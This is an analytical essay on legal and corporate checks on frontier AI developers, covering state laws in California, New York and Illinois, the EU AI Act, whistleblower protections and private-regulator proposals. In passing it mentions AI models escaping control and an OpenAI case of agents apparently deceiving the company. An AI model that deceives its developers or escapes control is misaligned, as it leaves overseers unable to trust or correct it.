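The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

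The law makes it harder for a new chief executive to ignore an old promise, because a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause from its framework by explaining why, as Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, for at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

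The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can also write rules. It could therefore tighten some requirements without a new statute. Developers must tell the office who owns them, but a listed company has to name only owners with a stake of 50% or more. Meta might therefore not have to name Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes but only a small part of the stock.

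Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings.

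The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes, and it can redact trade secrets and national security matters before publishing the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

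An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal whether companies choose their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared factories that hired their own pollution auditors with factories that were randomly assigned one. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and a second team rechecked some of their work. They were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Illinois has banned auditors' fees that depend on the result, but an AI developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

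| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
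| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Without undue delay | The European Commission can test models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that an AI model carries out unsupervised, or a model that escapes control. Grok's sexualised images, which hurt people one at a time, would not qualify. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have triggered the duty to report, since nobody is known to have been injured. Another ground for reporting is deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could dispute whether its agents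 had deceived it in that way.

### Europe's stronger powers

The EU AI Act gives a regulator more direct control. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company with $60 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.8 billion.

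These powers do not depend on who runs the company, but they are too new for anyone to judge how firmly the Commission will use them. A developer can also avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Keeping a model out would protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse, but not from an attacker who uses it elsewhere.

None of these laws replaces limits on what a government may do with AI. The state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could override some of the law's requirements by writing conflicting terms into its contracts. The EU Act bans a few government uses, such as social scoring, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

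### Who can weaken the laws

A chief executive cannot repeal a statute, but companies can lobby against it before it passes. An early version of New York's AI safety bill required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. After pressure from the technology industry, the governor then signed a version that further reduced developers' duties, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

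Opponents can also attack a law before it has much effect. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a broader AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed many important requirements for safety and testing.

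The Justice Department has a task force, ordered by Trump in December 2025, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Trump cannot repeal those laws himself, and Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a change that would let stricter state laws survive.

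*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. That makes a federal law that simply wipes out state rules less likely. The technology industry still wants a single standard. At a debate on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. The same article quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, as saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposal to freeze state rules for that long.

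Schruers has a point about cost, and the public would lose little if the national standard were as strict as the best state law. But companies would then need to persuade only one legislature to weaken the standard.

### Inspectors inside the company

Outside evaluators can check whether what a company publishes is true. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let them work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can watch what the company does, which answers Tallarita's objection that outsiders cannot judge a leader's character.

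What the evaluators can find depends on what they are allowed to see. Somebody who tests models before release could learn that a model is good at hacking, but would need records of internal use to learn that a chief executive is using it against his rivals. Evaluators would need to see the contracts to detect a dangerous exception made for a customer, and those might be confidential or classified.

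The companies can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily, so an evaluator who hopes to keep hers has a reason to soften her criticism. If she published a finding that embarrassed the company and still had access a year later, that would be good evidence that the arrangement works. A law could protect evaluators by stating what they may see and to whom they must report.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord with Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Google, Meta and xAI have the most to improve, judging by their low scores for board risk committees in SaferAI's study. At Meta and xAI, Zuckerberg and Musk would still control who sat on the boards that chose the committee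 members.

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. An intelligence chief understands secret uses of AI better than most officials, but he also speaks for agencies that may want fewer limits on surveillance. That makes him a poor choice to protect the public from the state's misuse of AI.

### Employees who refuse or speak up

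Employees may learn of misuse before any inspector does, and a company that depends on them cannot easily ignore them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles. The employees had changed the company's policy even though they had no vote on the board and no legal help.

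Their victory did not last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Google removed its ban on weapons work in 2025. Google had also become less willing to give in to protests, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

Employees can use the same power for other ends, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced the board to take Altman back. Owning shares gives them a reason to put revenue first, according to the Harvard chapter on amoral drift. An Anthropic engineer with 50,000 shares held $4.15 million in stock at the offering price. If refusing a contract lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose about $207,500. A colleague paid only a salary would lose nothing immediately.

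Once employees have sold their shares, the same wealth makes it easier to resign. A stock-market listing could make this easier still, because employees would no longer have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. But those who care most about safety may then leave, and the company would lose the people most likely to object from the inside.

In May 2024 Vox reported that people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he believed the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from such promises. Kokotajlo's refusal and the journalist's work led to this change, which no director is known to have asked for.

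California's SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers at AI developers. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any who are accused in a report.

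California's AI whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager who discovered a secret surveillance contract would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not those who report something harmful but legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. The Illinois act has similar protections but creates no right to sue, and New York's has no section on whistleblowers. European law is broader. It includes contractors, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and in some circumstances protects people who go to the press.

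Fiefia's 2026 bill in Utah would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to introduce it again. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, which should provide the first evidence of how well that state's protections work.

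### Changes to the company's own design

Companies could make some improvements without a regulator. For example, Anthropic could publish the complete agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so that outsiders knew which majority can overrule the trustees. As Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it’s really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to disclose much. Publication would stop a company from taking credit for a check that its founders could easily remove, though it would not make the trustees more willing to act.

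A board is also more likely to resist a chief executive who did not choose its members. Novo Nordisk's employees elect four of its directors, and those four stayed when the company's foundation replaced most of the board in 2025. AI companies could let their staff elect a few directors too, although employees with large shareholdings might vote for directors who put revenue first. An outside body, such as a scientific academy, could also nominate some directors. A controlling shareholder would have to agree to either arrangement, and could reverse it later unless the charter required someone else's consent.

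Outsiders need a way to enforce the duties that directors already have. Delaware could let its attorney general sue the directors of a public-benefit corporation for neglecting the public benefit, as she already can with a charity's directors. She could then act even if shareholders were happy with the profits. But attorneys general are elected and have limited budgets, so they might avoid a popular company or pursue an unpopular one.

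Protecting a chatbot's instructions requires a more technical safeguard. xAI had a review process in May 2025, when somebody bypassed it and changed Grok's prompt. A stronger system would reject any change until two people had approved it, and would keep a log that nobody at the company could delete. This would stop a lone engineer but would be much weaker against a chief executive who could dismiss both approvers, since checks that depend on the same person tend to fail together. Sending the log to an outside auditor would at least make it harder for the executive to hide the change. The log would also have to cover changes engineers make to the chatbot's behavior through training.

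### Private regulators under public licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes moving much of the checking to private regulators. A government commission would license several of them. An AI developer could choose to join one, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's model could no longer sue the developer for damages. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

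Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern such misuse because judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards, and plaintiffs would tend to sue whichever company had the most money. He compares AI with electricity, since nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes its customers commit with a computer. He also expects competing regulators to find better and cheaper methods than a single agency would, including using AI for monitoring.

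Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the protection from lawsuits of every developer it had certified. This works only if revocation is likely enough. If a lenient regulator saves a developer $50 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $1 billion, the developer gains by staying unless the yearly chance of revocation is above 5%. A commission might also hesitate to punish a regulator whose clients included most of the industry, because revocation would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

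Victims could lose a great deal under this plan. Someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a chatbot would have to prove that the developer was grossly negligent or worse, when ordinary carelessness might have been enough before. Ball offers softer versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

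Membership is voluntary, so a founder who did not fear lawsuits could stay out. Ball names *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as a main inspiration, but that paper would have required companies to choose a regulator. Ball acknowledges that many of the best inspectors would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. He suggests requiring inspectors to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and limiting how many of them the regulators can hire.

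His plan mainly addresses physical harm and lost property. Companies would remain liable for damage they do with their own models, which matters if a leader misuses them. But a leader who used AI to gain political influence, or a ministry that used it to watch protesters, might never cause the kind of injury that leads to a lawsuit.

### The risk of giving the state more control

A government can use its power to stop reckless AI companies to put pressure on careful ones too. The Pentagon used its existing powers to punish Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use. If the administration had also controlled which models could be sold, it could have withheld permission until Amodei gave way. Anyone who relies on suppliers to refuse government demands therefore has reason to fear a strong AI regulator.

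The state laws carry little of this risk because they give officials little power. California officials can read confidential reports and sue for a modest fine, but they cannot order a developer to release a model or change its instructions. The European Commission can remove a model from the market. That power is more useful against a dangerous product, but it would also do more harm if a government used it to punish a refusal. Ball tries to limit the problem by allowing his commission to investigate regulators and grant or revoke their licences, but not to write broad rules of its own. Some of its members would come from government agencies, and Congress and the president would each appoint others. A president could still appoint loyal people where the law let him, and threaten a regulator that certified a company he disliked.

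Splitting the powers among several bodies gives better protection than giving them all to one. One body could inspect companies, another could decide on penalties, and courts could review both. State attorneys general answer to different voters from the president, so they could still prosecute a company if the White House ignored its misconduct. Several agencies with overlapping powers would cost companies more and would sometimes contradict one another, but the public would not have to depend on any single agency.

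None of this helps much when a company's leaders and the government want the same thing. The government does not need to pressure a supplier that willingly sells it a surveillance system, and state AI laws do not cover the federal government's lawful use of such a system. Legislators would have to restrict the agencies that use these systems directly. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.
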